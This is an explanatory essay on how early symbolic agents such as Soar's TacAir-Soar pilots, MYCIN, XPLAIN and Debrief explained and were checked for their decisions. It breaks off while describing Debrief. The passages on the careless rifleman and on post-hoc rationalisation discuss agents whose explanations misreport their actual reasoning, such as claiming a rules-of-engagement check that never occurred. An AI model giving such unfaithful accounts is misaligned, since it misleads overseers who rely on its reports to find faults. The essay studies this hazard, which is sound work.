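# Explaining and verifying the decisions of early symbolic agents

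## Symbolic agents and why their users asked for reasons and checks

A symbolic agent is a computer program that chooses actions by manipulating explicit, readable structures such as rules, goals and beliefs. From the 1970s to the 2000s, researchers built symbolic agents to advise physicians, fly simulated aircraft in military exercises and control spacecraft. People wrote most of the agents' knowledge by hand, in a notation that other programmers could read. A neural network's behaviour, by contrast, depends on large arrays of numbers set by training.

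Readable parts did not make the decisions easy to follow. In a large agent many rules act at once, and what they do depends on facts and goals that change from second to second. A physician at a terminal or an instructor watching a screen saw the outcome and little else. Users therefore asked for two things: an account of why the program had decided as it did, and grounds for believing that it would act correctly in cases nobody had yet seen. (Words such as "belief" and "goal" stand here for data structures. They do not imply that the program has a mental life.)

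### How a Soar agent decides

A cognitive architecture is the fixed machinery (memories, a decision procedure, a learning mechanism) on which an agent's task knowledge runs. Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is one of the two oldest and most widely used. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes how it works. All Soar agents have the same machinery, and their builders supply only the knowledge. In the 1990s, a team that included Laird used Soar to build TacAir-Soar, an automated fighter pilot for battlefield simulations. A single interception by one of these pilots uses most of the machinery.

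The pilot leads a pair of F-14D fighters on patrol in front of an airfield. Its pre-flight briefing included rules of engagement (for example, it must positively identify an aircraft as an enemy before firing) and commit criteria, the conditions under which it should leave its patrol to attack. The criteria cover any enemy aircraft heading for the airfield and no others. Its long-range radar now picks up two aircraft.

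These contacts first enter working memory, which holds the agent's current facts, goals and perceptions. The simulator sends numbers and symbols, so the pilot receives an altitude of 10,000 feet as a figure and does not have to interpret an image of the altimeter.

Soar then runs its production rules, which are if-then rules that fire when their conditions match the contents of working memory. All the matching rules fire in parallel. Some draw conclusions, such as that the two aircraft are hostile and that they are approaching the airfield. Such a conclusion lasts only as long as the facts behind it, so if the aircraft turned away, Soar would remove the conclusion that they were approaching. Other rules propose operators, which are units of action or inference that Soar can select and apply. Here, a rule would propose the operator "intercept". Still other rules record preferences among the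 proposed operators, such as that one is better than another or that Soar should reject a third. When no more rules fire, a fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to select an operator. Rules for applying it then fire, commands go out to the agent's aircraft, and the cycle starts again.

Laird contrasts Soar with rule-based systems that decide what to do by picking a single rule to fire on each cycle. A Soar rule supplies knowledge relevant to a choice, and several rules may bear on the same choice, so the reason for what the agent did need not be contained in any single rule.

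No rule can carry out a whole interception in one step, so the "intercept" operator stays selected from one cycle to the next. Soar treats this as an impasse, a sign that the agent has run out of knowledge it can use immediately, and opens a subgoal (Laird now prefers the word "substate"). Within the subgoal, the agent repeats the cycle of proposing, selecting and applying operators to work out how to intercept. The pilot selects an operator for using its missiles, but it is not in a position to fire one, so another subgoal opens. This continues until the pilot reaches an operator simple enough for rules to apply directly. By then it has built up the following stack.

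| Selected operator | What it is for |
|---|---|
| execute-mission | to protect the airfield for the assigned period |
| intercept | to destroy the approaching aircraft or drive them off |
| employ-missile | to do so with missiles |
| get-missile-LAR | to reach the launch acceptability region, from which a missile can be effective |
| cut-to-LS | to gain lateral separation, about 10 kilometres to the side of the opponent's line of flight |
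| just-turn | to send a new heading to the aircraft |

An observer can see an aircraft turn but cannot see the reasons for it, which are the five operators above the turn in the stack and the facts that led to each of them. The stack also changes during flight. If an opponent changes course, some of the rules that supported the lower operators stop matching, Soar withdraws what those rules had added, and the pilot chooses another manoeuvre. A detailed plan would fail at the first such change, so the pilot commits only to something general, such as attacking from the right-hand side, and works out the rest as it flies.

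An impasse can also occur when the rules propose no operator, or when they propose several without enough preferences to decide between them. In the second case, the agent can use the subgoal to simulate each option and compare the results, which amounts to planning.

Working through a subgoal takes time, so Soar can save the result as a new rule, or chunk. This learning mechanism, called chunking, runs whenever a subgoal produces a result that the level above can use. Soar traces backwards through the rules that produced the result and collects every fact from the higher level that those rules tested. These facts become the conditions of the chunk, and the result becomes its action. For example, a pilot might work out in a subgoal which turn to make for a target at a particular distance and on a particular line of flight. With a chunk for that case, it would make the same turn next time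 without an impasse. Facts that existed only inside the subgoal do not appear in the chunk, so it records the situation and the answer but not the steps between them.

Chunking also gives an agent rules that no programmer wrote, which makes the agent harder to check. Laird describes a recent redesign that ensures the new rules are correct relative to the reasoning they summarise. The rules can still be wrong about the world, because a chunk preserves any bad reasoning in the subgoal. TacAir-Soar's builders avoided most of the problem by writing the tactical knowledge in advance and leaving learning in flight for later. But Debrief, a program for explaining the pilots' decisions, relied heavily on chunks.

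The other common design is the BDI agent, which programmers write in terms of beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (plans the agent has adopted). It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work in the 1980s on how people commit to plans so that they don't have to keep reconsidering what to do. A typical BDI agent has a library of ready-made plans, each with an event that triggers it and a condition that the agent's beliefs must meet. When an event occurs, the agent adopts one of the plans that fit as an intention and carries it out step by step, dropping it if a step fails or the goal no longer matters. For example, a BDI fighter pilot would have the belief that hostile aircraft were approaching and the goal of protecting the airfield, and would adopt "intercept" as an intention. A BDI language has fixed places for goals and beliefs, where someone who wants the agent's reasons can look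 for them, whereas Soar leaves the form of goals to the agent's programmer.

### Explanation, verification, validation and trust

Suppose the pilot fires a missile. An explanation is an account of why it did so. A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the decision, which may not be the ones that make the best story. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, for instance that the pilot never fires at an aircraft it has not identified. Validation checks that the behaviour is right for its real purpose, which in a training exercise is to act as a trained pilot would.

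A program can pass one of these checks and fail the other. When a fighter turns a full circle, it loses radar contact with everything around it. If three blips then reappear, a human pilot has to work out which aircraft they are from the elapsed time and their likely speeds. A program with free access to the simulator's data could label all three at once. It would satisfy any specification that required correct labels, but it would be a poor opponent to train against because no person could do the same. TacAir-Soar's builders restricted its inputs to what a pilot in a cockpit would have, so it had to work out which aircraft were which.

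Trust is a user's willingness to rely on a program. Good explanations, proofs and tests can give users reasons for trust. But trust can also grow without good reasons, for example after a fluent but false explanation or a demonstration that happened to go well. A rise in trust is therefore not in itself evidence that a system has improved.

### What physicians wanted from a computer consultant

The first of these demands to be quantified came from medicine. In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe developed MYCIN at Stanford, a program that used production rules to recommend treatment for infections. It never came into clinical use. Earlier surveys had mostly asked physicians how they felt about computers in general. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked what a consultation program would have to be able to do before physicians would accept it.

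Teach and Shortliffe surveyed two groups of physicians. The first had registered for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing in August 1980, and 85 of them (90 per cent) completed the questionnaire. The second was a random sample of 149 from the Stanford medical faculty and affiliated physicians practising nearby, of whom 61 (41 per cent) replied. Nearly half of the 146 respondents had never used a computer. The questionnaire covered eight possible applications, 17 statements about how consultation programs might affect medicine, and 15 statements about what such programs should be able to do. Physicians rated each of these last 15 statements on a five-point scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

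The demand that programs should be able to explain their diagnostic and treatment decisions came first, with a mean of 1.42. These are some of the others:

| A consultation program should … | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| explain its decisions to physician users | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| be portable, so that physicians can use it at any time and place | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 | 0.94 |
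| display common sense | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 | 1.33 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 | 1.31 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 | 1.13 |

Explanation also had the smallest standard deviation of the 15 items, so it was the item the physicians disagreed about least. On average, they did not insist that a program be free of error. This makes sense if they expected to stay in charge, because a physician who can see the reasons for advice has some chance of catching bad advice. They also cared much more that a program could explain its conclusions than that it thought as they did.

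Academic physicians had higher hopes for consultation programs than private practitioners, but the groups' demands hardly differed. The tutorial raised the participants' demands overall, from a mean of 0.44 to 0.72, but didn't change the relative importance of the items. However, only half of the participants filled in the second questionnaire.

It is unclear how far the result applies beyond Stanford. In a footnote, Teach and Shortliffe warned that they could not generalise with certainty to physicians nationally, because nearly all of their respondents either worked in academic medicine or had ties to it. Yet in their recommendations they wrote that there was no reason to expect a markedly different result from a national survey. It is safer to follow the footnote. Teach and Shortliffe also concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate. They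 based this prediction on how physicians rated features on a form, and physicians might act differently when given an actual program to accept or reject, which nobody in the study was.

They recommended that a system justify its advice "in terms that are understandable and persuasive". A justification can be persuasive without being faithful to the system's reasoning, and the questionnaire had not asked physicians which of these qualities they wanted.

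### TacAir-Soar and the demands of military training

The pressure from military simulation had a different origin. In the first half of the 1990s, the US Defense Department's research agency was planning networked battlefield simulations with around 50,000 vehicles and other units. Because of cost, people could operate only about 1,000 of them, so computers would have to control the rest. The semi-automated forces then in service could drive in formation or engage an enemy, but they needed a human controller for anything more complex. Controllers took about six months to train and were easily overloaded in a busy engagement. TacAir-Soar was part of a programme to replace these forces with ones that needed no human controller.

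Such forces had to act as people would. Trainees who can tell automated opponents from human ones learn to exploit the machines' habits, which does not help them against a human enemy. The builders therefore gave TacAir-Soar human limitations as well as tactics. For example, its aircraft never performed manoeuvres with G-forces that a human pilot could not sustain.

In November 1994 the system's pilots flew in an exercise that linked 19 sites in the United States and Europe, and more than once they shot down human pilots in simulators. The largest test was the Synthetic Theater of War exercise of October 1997. Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999) report in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (*AI Magazine*) that the exercise ran for 48 continuous hours and that TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in it. The system could carry out most of the missions that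 the American military flies in such aircraft, and it could accept new orders in flight. It made about 700 flights, or roughly fifteen an hour. Military experts watched and judged its behaviour, but at that rate they could not have examined every decision closely.

Closer attention would not have been enough. Johnson argued in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (1994) that such agents are hard to validate from the outside because their behaviour depends on how they assess the situation and on goals that change from moment to moment. In the interception, for example, a fighter pilot cannot see an enemy missile on radar because the missile is too small. The pilot has to infer a launch from the way the enemy aircraft manoeuvres, and if it infers one, it breaks off its attack and turns sharply to survive. When no missile is in the air, an observer sees the fighter abandon a good position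 for no apparent reason, and cannot tell whether the agent made a sensible but mistaken inference or its rules are faulty. The agents also do a lot that an observer cannot see. By Johnson's count, more than 6,000 production rules fired in a typical TacAir-Soar run.

Johnson also wrote that potential users of simulated forces attached great importance to explanation, just as potential users of medical programs did, but he cited only the survey of physicians. He gave no figures for officers or instructors, so the claim about military demand rests on the word of people who knew the field. It is believable because pilots customarily go through a debriefing after a mission, in which an instructor or superior officer asks them what happened and why they acted as they did at important moments. When an automated pilot takes a human pilot's place in the exercise, nobody is there to answer those questions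 for it.

Trainees also stood to benefit from explanations. In an after-action review, participants in a military exercise discuss what happened, why, and what to do better. Core, Lane and colleagues (2006), in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, cite a US Army field manual under which the opposing force takes part in the review. Instructors often play that force, and they can tell trainees how they interpreted the unit's moves and reacted to them. Friendly troops describe how an order turned into the actions of individual soldiers. When software plays these roles, trainees have no one to ask. Simulators of the period could count casualties, list the objectives taken and replay events, but Core and colleagues objected that none of this explains the causes. A trainee who has lost half a platoon can watch the ambush again without learning what gave away the platoon's position.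 They base their argument on what armies already did in live exercises, and cite no measurement of how much more trainees learn when they hear the reasons.

### The rifleman and the rules of engagement

Armed forces also use simulations to predict how an operation would turn out, which requires the simulated soldiers to behave realistically and follow doctrine. Checking this behavior was costly for the people who built and approved the simulations, because observers could not question the simulated soldiers and could only watch run after run in the hope of catching a mistake.

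Core and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a simulated rifleman that fires without first checking its rules of engagement. In most situations the omission makes no difference, because the rules permit fire when an enemy soldier appears and a correctly built rifleman would fire too. The two behave differently only when there is a target and the rules forbid the shot. An observer looking for the fault must watch runs until that happens and then notice that the shot broke the rules in force.

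A rare error can go unseen through many runs. Suppose that a forbidden shot occurs in one run out of a hundred (an invented figure, since Core and colleagues give none). If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them all look clean is 0.99 to the power *n*. That chance is still about 37 per cent after 100 runs, and it takes about 300 runs to bring it down to 5 per cent. Rarer situations need proportionately more runs, and they may be the ones that matter most.

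Alternatively, a user can pick any single shot, even a proper one, and ask the rifleman agent why it fired. If its reasons do not include checking the rules of engagement, the user can see the fault from one run.

This is the problem of a right action taken for a wrong reason. The permitted shot is correct, and examining it will reveal no fault, but the process behind it will produce a wrong action as soon as circumstances change. Similarly, a pilot agent with a rule to intercept every radar contact would appear to make no mistakes in an exercise where every contact was an enemy approaching the airfield. The questioner learns from the agent's reasons how it would act in situations that have not come up.

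The method depends on faithful answers. Suppose a programmer had written the rifleman's replies separately from its behaviour, and the stock reply to "why did you fire?" mentioned the rules of engagement because doctrine requires soldiers to check them. If the rifleman had not checked them, the reply would hide the fault and falsely reassure the observer. An incomplete answer can cause the opposite mistake, by suggesting that a check never took place when the explanation program merely left it out. Even a faithful answer can fail to reveal a fault, as when a rifleman consults an outdated copy of its rules and correctly reports that it consulted them.

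Core and colleagues use the rifleman example as an argument. They did not count how many faults observers find by questioning agents and how many by watching them. They do report finding several bugs while connecting their explanation program to a simulated doctor, a character that American officers could practise negotiating with. To connect it, they had to import the model of the doctor's physical actions, with the preconditions and effects of each. Making the reasons explicit enough to explain exposed the bugs in this model before anyone had questioned the doctor.

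### Agents without a supervisor

A physician can disregard a consultation program, and the controller of semi-automated forces can step in when the automatic response is inadequate, but an autonomous agent has no such supervisor. Fox and Krause (2013), in *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems*, saw this as a gap in the theory of decision-making. They identified it early, as their text revises a keynote address from March 1991. Fox and Krause, who worked on programs to support general practitioners at a cancer research institute in London, observed that designers of decision aids had put little effort into representing the decision itself, apparently because they could rely on knowledgeable users to supervise it critically. Without such users, the agent has to do part of the supervision. It must recognise that a decision is needed, identify what it knows that is relevant, collect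 the options, and check whether the grounds for its beliefs still hold.

To make this possible Fox and Krause attached reasons to every conclusion. Their basic unit is an argument, which they write as

KB ⊢ (P, S, G)

It means that the program can derive from the knowledge base KB an argument about the proposition P, with the sign S and the grounds G. In the simplest version, the sign has one of four values: confirmed, eliminated, supported or opposed. The grounds are the facts the argument starts from and the theories that connect them with P. For instance, if a patient is elderly and has lost weight, the program can derive an argument with the sign "supported" for the proposition that the patient has cancer, and its grounds include those two facts.

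The program then looks at all the arguments it has about P and classifies the proposition:

- P is conceivable if no argument eliminates it.
- P is possible if it is conceivable and at least one argument supports it.
- P is plausible if it is possible and no argument opposes it.
- P is confirmed if it is conceivable and at least one argument confirms it.

If the only argument is the one from age and weight loss, the program rates cancer as plausible. If a test result then provides an argument against cancer, the rating drops to possible, and the program can name the argument responsible. If the patient's weight turns out to have been recorded wrongly, the supporting argument loses one of its grounds and no longer holds, so cancer becomes merely conceivable. The recorded grounds are useful to a human reader, and the program also needs them to identify which conclusions to give up.

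Fox and Krause could offer evidence only about accuracy. In 1980, Fox and two colleagues had published a comparison of two diagnostic methods, using the records of some 400 patients with one of five gastrointestinal conditions. A set of rules without any probabilities made the right diagnosis roughly 70 per cent of the time, about as often as a program that calculated probabilities, and requested only half of the available symptom data. So explicit, qualitative reasons need not make decisions worse, at least in that clinic's range of cases. Fox and Krause offered only argument for the claim that autonomous agents require such reasons, and said that their own work on autonomous systems had a lower priority for the time being.

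Some 26 years after that keynote, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, stated the requirement from the side of the people who deal with the agent. Their example is a robot that plans a military mission, carries it out with little or no contact, and then reports to a human supervisor who asks questions. They used the term "explainable agency" for the general ability to explain decisions and the reasoning behind them, and they broke it down into four abilities:

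- The agent can explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each, and why it preferred the one it chose.
- It can report what it did, in more or less detail as the listener requires, and relate its actions to its inferences, goals and plans.
- It can explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and can discuss what it would have done in other circumstances.
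- It can put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

Langley and colleagues knew of no system that had all four abilities. They considered Johnson's work on air combat and a later system for small infantry units to be among the closest, but noted that the agents in both reacted to events using knowledge their builders had supplied and did not generate their own plans. The first ability on the list therefore hardly applied to them. A TacAir-Soar pilot could explain why it had turned, but it could not report on a comparison of several complete mission plans because it had never made one.

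As with the earlier military demand, no survey supported this one. Langley and colleagues appealed to cases in which a reader would want to know the reason, such as a self-driving car that takes an unfamiliar turn while carrying a passenger, or a military robot that abandons a high-priority goal to pursue another. They were more specific about how to tell whether an agent had met the demand. An agent might have all four abilities and still explain itself badly, so they wanted people to judge its answers for clarity and suitability. They also suggested a more objective test, which is whether people who have questioned an agent can then predict what it will do in new situations. For example, an observer who has properly questioned the careless rifleman should be able to predict the forbidden shot.

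An agent with all four abilities could still give a convincing but false explanation. In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) later argued that a plausible rationalisation after the event should not count as an explanation when the agent's actual decision procedure is impossible to interpret. He held that an explanation must give genuine insight into why the agent acted, so the agent has to make its decisions transparently. For a program made of readable rules, the most direct way to meet this condition is to show the user which rules fired, and the builders of MYCIN had started there.

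## Explanations from rule traces and recorded design reasons

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the project's work on explanation, describes a command called RULE that Shortliffe added in the program's early days. When MYCIN asked a question, the user could type RULE to see the rule that had prompted it, displayed as Lisp code. The researchers agreed that the rule would also be useful to physicians if it appeared in English, so they wrote a translator. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY, which a user could repeat to see the whole chain of reasoning, and added a second command, HOW.

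### WHY and HOW

MYCIN reasoned backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it collected the rules with conclusions about identity and tried them in turn. If a rule depended on a fact MYCIN did not have, finding that fact became a subgoal, which it pursued by trying further rules or prompting the physician. It recorded every goal in a "history tree", along with the rules it had tried and the reason for any failure.

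Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give an example in which a laboratory has grown a bacterium from a patient's blood. It involves three rules, which in simplified form are:

- Rule 003: if the culture came from a sterile source, and the organism shares certain properties with a known member of its category, then it is probably that member (0.9).
- Rule 037: if the organism is gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen), and the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, then its category is probably Enterobacteriaceae (0.8).
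- Rule 027: given certain evidence, the organism is probably facultative (0.8) but may be anaerobic (0.2).

The numbers are certainty factors, which run from −1 to 1 and express how strongly a rule supports its conclusion.

MYCIN's goal is to identify the organism. Rule 003 could identify it but depends on the organism's category, so determining the category becomes a subgoal. Rule 037 could determine the category, and MYCIN has already established three of the rule's four conditions. To test the fourth, MYCIN asks the physician whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital.

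The physician can type WHY to ask why MYCIN's question matters. MYCIN then moves one step up its tree of goals and rules, from the question to the rule that uses the answer and the goal that the rule serves. It replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and prints Rule 037 with the established conditions separated from the one still open. If the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves up to Rule 003 and replies that the category is needed to determine the organism's identity.

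HOW moves down the tree. The physician can point to the condition that the organism is facultative and ask how MYCIN established it. MYCIN then lists the rules that contributed to the conclusion, in this case only Rule 027. If the physician asks the same about the gram stain, MYCIN cites the physician's own answer to question 11.

Users could also type questions in English, which MYCIN interpreted with a dictionary of about 1,400 words and about 50 sentence patterns. Some of these questions were about things MYCIN had not done. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, for example, MYCIN searched for rules that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and found one, Rule 033. It reported that this rule required a spherical organism, but it had already recorded the organism as a rod.

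MYCIN could do all this because its developers built every rule from a library of 60 basic elements. The explanation program had a template for each element, so it could read a new rule as soon as someone added it. It read the same rules that MYCIN ran, so it had no stock replies that could hide a fault, as the careless rifleman's might. In *Explanation* (1980), Davis describes TEIRESIAS, his program for explaining and correcting MYCIN's reasoning. He ranked accuracy above ease of understanding, and admitted he was tempted to "dress things up just a bit". His method covered only what MYCIN did with rules, so it could not explain much of the final choice of drugs, which Lisp code made by balancing coverage against side effects and the number of drugs.

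Few users want to see every definition in a long chain of reasoning, so Davis let them choose the size of the steps. He measured the distance a rule covers as −log CF, where CF is the rule's certainty factor. A definition has a CF of 1, so its distance is 0. Using natural logarithms, Rule 003 covers a distance of 0.105 and Rule 037 covers 0.223. TEIRESIAS scaled the total distance from the question to the top goal to 10, so the command WHY 4 covered four-tenths of it in one answer. Davis acknowledged that the measure was crude. Certainty factors are not probabilities, and the formula ignores how familiar a physician is with a rule.

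Traces worked well for people who were building the system. To demonstrate this, Davis removed a rule from MYCIN and ran a case. The program wrongly suggested *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, partly because it had failed to determine the organism's category. When asked HOW it had established that the category was unknown, it listed two rules that had failed and, on further questioning, the conditions they had failed on. Davis, acting as the expert, could see that a rule was missing and started to enter a new one. He had planted the fault himself, so the session does not show how often other experts would succeed.

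### What the rules left out

WHY and HOW were much less useful to a user who wanted to know whether a rule was right. Davis gave the example of a rule that a gram-negative, facultative rod acquired in hospital may be a pseudomonas (0.2). The reason for the rule is that certain bacteria are very common in hospitals, but MYCIN had no representation of that fact, so it could not justify the rule to a user who asked. Davis accepted that such questions have to stop somewhere, because the user can go on to ask why those bacteria are common in hospitals, but MYCIN could not answer even the first question. It also could not explain why it had asked the user a question at a particular moment, or why it had asked that question instead of another.

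Davis assumed from the start that replaying a program's actions, at the right level of detail, can explain them. He saw this assumption as perhaps the greatest limitation of his approach. People often explain a solution quite differently from the way they found it, because solving the problem has given them a simpler view of it.

Clancey reached his criticism by trying to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, recalls his surprise at how little the explanation facility could do for a student who used his tutoring program, GUIDON. He studied the rules to find out why. One of them has these five conditions:

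1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is some evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

Only the fifth condition is medical evidence for these two organisms. MYCIN tests conditions in order, so the first three make it establish that the patient has meningitis, and then that the meningitis is bacterial, before it considers alcohol. Working from the general to the particular is a sensible diagnostic strategy, but it was recorded only in the order of the conditions. The fourth condition keeps MYCIN from asking the physician whether a child is an alcoholic. All five conditions look alike when MYCIN prints the rule, so a student can't tell which purpose each one serves.

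In other places, the order had no medical meaning, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal by number, and they were numbered in the order people had entered them. For example, it tried the alcoholism rule before the steroids rule because they were numbers 535 and 543. A student who looked for a medical reason for this order would have been misled.

The rules also left out their own justification. One rule barred MYCIN from prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight, but did not include the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A physician who knows this can also tell when to break the rule, because discoloured teeth are better than death from an infection.

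Clancey found that physicians often could not justify the rules they followed, or did so slowly and tentatively. He concluded that the rules they wrote lacked this reasoning because they no longer went through it when they diagnosed patients. Students still need the reasons, if only to remember the rules.

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds, which he called strategy, structure and support. Strategy is the plan for ordering goals and hypotheses. Structure is the set of categories that connects a plan with medical facts, such as the division of causes into common and unusual. Support is the reason a rule holds. He then examined several other knowledge-based programs, in fields from chemistry to speech understanding, and found no support knowledge in any of them. In the 1970s he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but he later wrote that it would have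 been more accurate to call it the project's representations of what three doctors knew.

William Swartout's criticism applied to programs with or without rules. Swartout (1981), in *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs*, argued that translating a program's code or trace into English can show users what the program does or did, but not why that is reasonable, unless a programmer has written the answer in advance as canned text. Programmers need the justification while writing the program, but they leave it out of the code because the program runs without it.

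Swartout and Johanna Moore returned to the subject in 1993. Johnson cites them, along with Davis and Clancey, for the view that explanations based on rule traces contain too much implementation detail and too little about the domain or the reasons for the system's design. The excess detail was a particular problem for his simulated pilots, whose rules fired thousands of times in a run.

### Deriving the program from its reasons

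Swartout worked on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that adjusted doses of the heart drug digitalis. According to an introduction to Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, the program performed very well, but it needed better explanations. Swartout's remedy was a system called XPLAIN, in which people write down the reasons first and the computer derives the program from them. Suppose that the program should give a lower dose to patients with low potassium. In a simplified illustration, the steps would be:

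1. People write down facts about the field, which form the domain model. Low potassium makes dangerous heart rhythms more likely, and so does digitalis. These facts do not tell the program to do anything.
2. People write down domain principles, which say how to act. One principle might be that if a patient's condition and a drug both increase the same danger, the program should check for the condition and reduce the dose if it is present. This principle does not mention potassium or digitalis.
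3. An automatic programmer starts from an abstract goal, such as choosing a safe dose of digitalis. It looks for a principle that serves the goal, fills in the details from the domain model, and so replaces the goal with more specific ones. It continues until it has steps that a computer can carry out, including one that tests for low potassium and lowers the dose.
4. XPLAIN keeps a record of this derivation, called the refinement structure, which connects each step of the finished program with the goals, principles and facts behind it.

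If a user asks why the program lowers the dose, XPLAIN can follow the record back from that step and explain that low potassium and digitalis both make dangerous rhythms more likely. A MYCIN-style trace could only show that low potassium calls for a lower dose. If someone adds the fact that high calcium increases the same danger, the automatic programmer can reuse the principle to derive a second test, which XPLAIN can explain in the same way.

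Swartout (1983) reports using *XPLAIN* to rebuild major portions of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, and judged that it explained the program's behaviour better than earlier methods had. In the mid-1980s he developed the approach further with Robert Neches and Moore in the Explainable Expert Systems project.

XPLAIN's explanations are faithful to the program because both come from the same facts and principles. They can still be wrong, since an error in the domain model will produce both a faulty program and a coherent justification for it.

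The main drawback is the work that people have to do before the program exists. They must state every relevant fact and principle explicitly enough for a computer to derive working code, including those that an expert normally takes for granted. Clancey did similar work when he reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new program, NEOMYCIN, which kept the strategy in separate general rules such as "if there are unusual causes, then pursue them". He needed many hours of consultation with MYCIN's original authors to work out what each condition was for, and he warned that such an approach could turn experts into taxonomists of their own knowledge. Davis had already concluded that designers must plan for explanation early, because they could not simply attach it to a finished system.

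Agents that act in real time presented further difficulties. Johnson wrote that a simulated pilot has to combine perception, quick reactions, planning, learning and geometric reasoning, among other abilities, under severe time limits. He thought it difficult to meet all these requirements at once with either Clancey's approach or Swartout's. Separate strategy rules like NEOMYCIN's take time to consult while the agent is running, and a pilot closing on an enemy may not have that time. Swartout's method derives the program beforehand, but it needs settled principles to start from, and Johnson pointed out that researchers were still investigating how to represent strategies and knowledge for simulated forces. Learning adds another difficulty, because a chunk that Soar creates during a mission cannot be part of a derivation that an automatic programmer finished before take-off.

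### Soar's tracing tools and Herbal's design notes

Soar's developers have therefore relied mostly on traces, though of a more detailed kind than MYCIN's. The Soar manual documents several commands for following a decision or a learned rule:

| Developer's question | Command | What it displays |
|---|---|---|
| What has the agent been doing? | trace | the selected operators and, at more detailed settings, rule firings and changes to working memory |
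| Why did it select this operator? | preferences | the preferences for and against the proposed operators, and the rules that created them |
| Why did this rule not fire? | production matches | how far the rule's conditions match working memory, and where the match fails |
| Where did this chunk come from? | explain | the rule firings in the subgoal that led to the chunk, and how its conditions depend on them |

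Suppose a fighter turns left when its programmer expected it to turn right. The programmer can stop the agent, display the preferences, and find that a rule rejected the right turn. If that rule is a chunk, meaning a rule Soar learned, the programmer can trace it back to the reasoning that produced it, provided Soar was recording that reasoning when it learned the chunk. Tracing a chunk is the best way to find out whether it rests on a mistake in the subgoal.

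The answers make most sense to someone who knows the rules. An instructor who asks why the fighter turned left would receive a list of rule names and variables. Some answers don't explain the choice even to the programmer. Laird explains that Soar also has numeric preferences, which represent the future reward the agent expects from an operator. The agent can adjust these values through reinforcement learning. If one turn has a value of 0.7 and the other 0.6, the trace shows which is higher but contains no tactical reason for the difference.

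A programmer who looks at working memory after the turn may also find that Soar has already withdrawn the conclusions that led to it. The agent cannot examine its own rules to explain the turn either. Johnson notes that Soar's designers deliberately prevented this because people have difficulty observing how their own memories work.

Steven Haynes, Mark Cohen and Frank Ritter proposed that programmers record their reasons while they write an agent. They used Herbal, a high-level language that represents an agent in terms such as goals, operators and conditions. A compiler turns Herbal code into Soar rules. A programmer who defines the operator "cut-to-LS", for example, could add a note that moving to one side of the opponent's line of flight helps the fighter get into position to launch its missile. The note stays with the operator, so another programmer or a user can read it later instead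 of working out the reason from the rules.

*Designs for explaining intelligent agents* (Haynes, Cohen and Ritter, 2009) developed this into a set of reusable designs, based on earlier explanation tools and a study of what users ask. The designs cover ontological, mechanistic and operational explanations, which roughly describe what the parts of an agent are, how they produce its behaviour, and how a person can use the agent. Haynes and colleagues argued that ready-made designs would also make explainable agents cheaper to build, because teams would not have to relearn the lessons of earlier projects.

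Such notes help programmers maintain someone else's agent and help users understand the purpose of a manoeuvre. They require much less machinery than XPLAIN because nobody has to derive the agent from them. But an instructor cannot learn from a note about an operator why the agent selected it at a particular moment, and still needs a record of the situation. A note's accuracy also depends on the programmer who wrote it, whereas XPLAIN's justifications are part of the derivation that produced the code. If a colleague later rewrites the operator for a different purpose and forgets to change the note, users will still read the old reason.

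## Debrief: finding the reasons for a decision by replaying it

Johnson built Debrief, a program that finds the reasons for a TacAir-Soar pilot's decisions. After the mission, Debrief puts the pilot back into the situation where it made a decision and has it decide again, first with all the facts and then with one removed. If removing a fact changes the action the pilot chooses, that fact was one of its reasons.

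Debrief avoids the excess detail of a rule trace by comparing the facts that go into a decision with the action that comes out, so the user never sees the rules in between. It doesn't need a complete record of the rules that fired, and nobody has to write the reasons in advance. REX, an earlier system, also connected decisions directly with facts, but it needed a separate knowledge base for explanation.

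### What the user sees

In Johnson's example, a fighter is on patrol when its radar picks up a bogey (an unidentified aircraft). An E2C, an aircraft that scans the airspace and passes information to the fighters, confirms that the bogey is hostile. The fighter closes in, destroys it with a missile and goes back to its patrol.

After the mission, the user opens a window, chooses a type of question and points to the event or statement it concerns. If the user points to the whole mission, Debrief summarizes it in sentences such as "I selected a missile" and can add diagrams. The user can then point to any sentence and ask about it.

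Suppose the user points to "I started using my weapons" and asks why. Debrief lists the facts that mattered, including that the pilot had already selected its intercept geometry (the path it would fly to reach the bogey) and that the rules of engagement allowed it to attack. Debrief also reports that, in slightly different circumstances, the pilot might have flown towards the bogey to reduce the distance.

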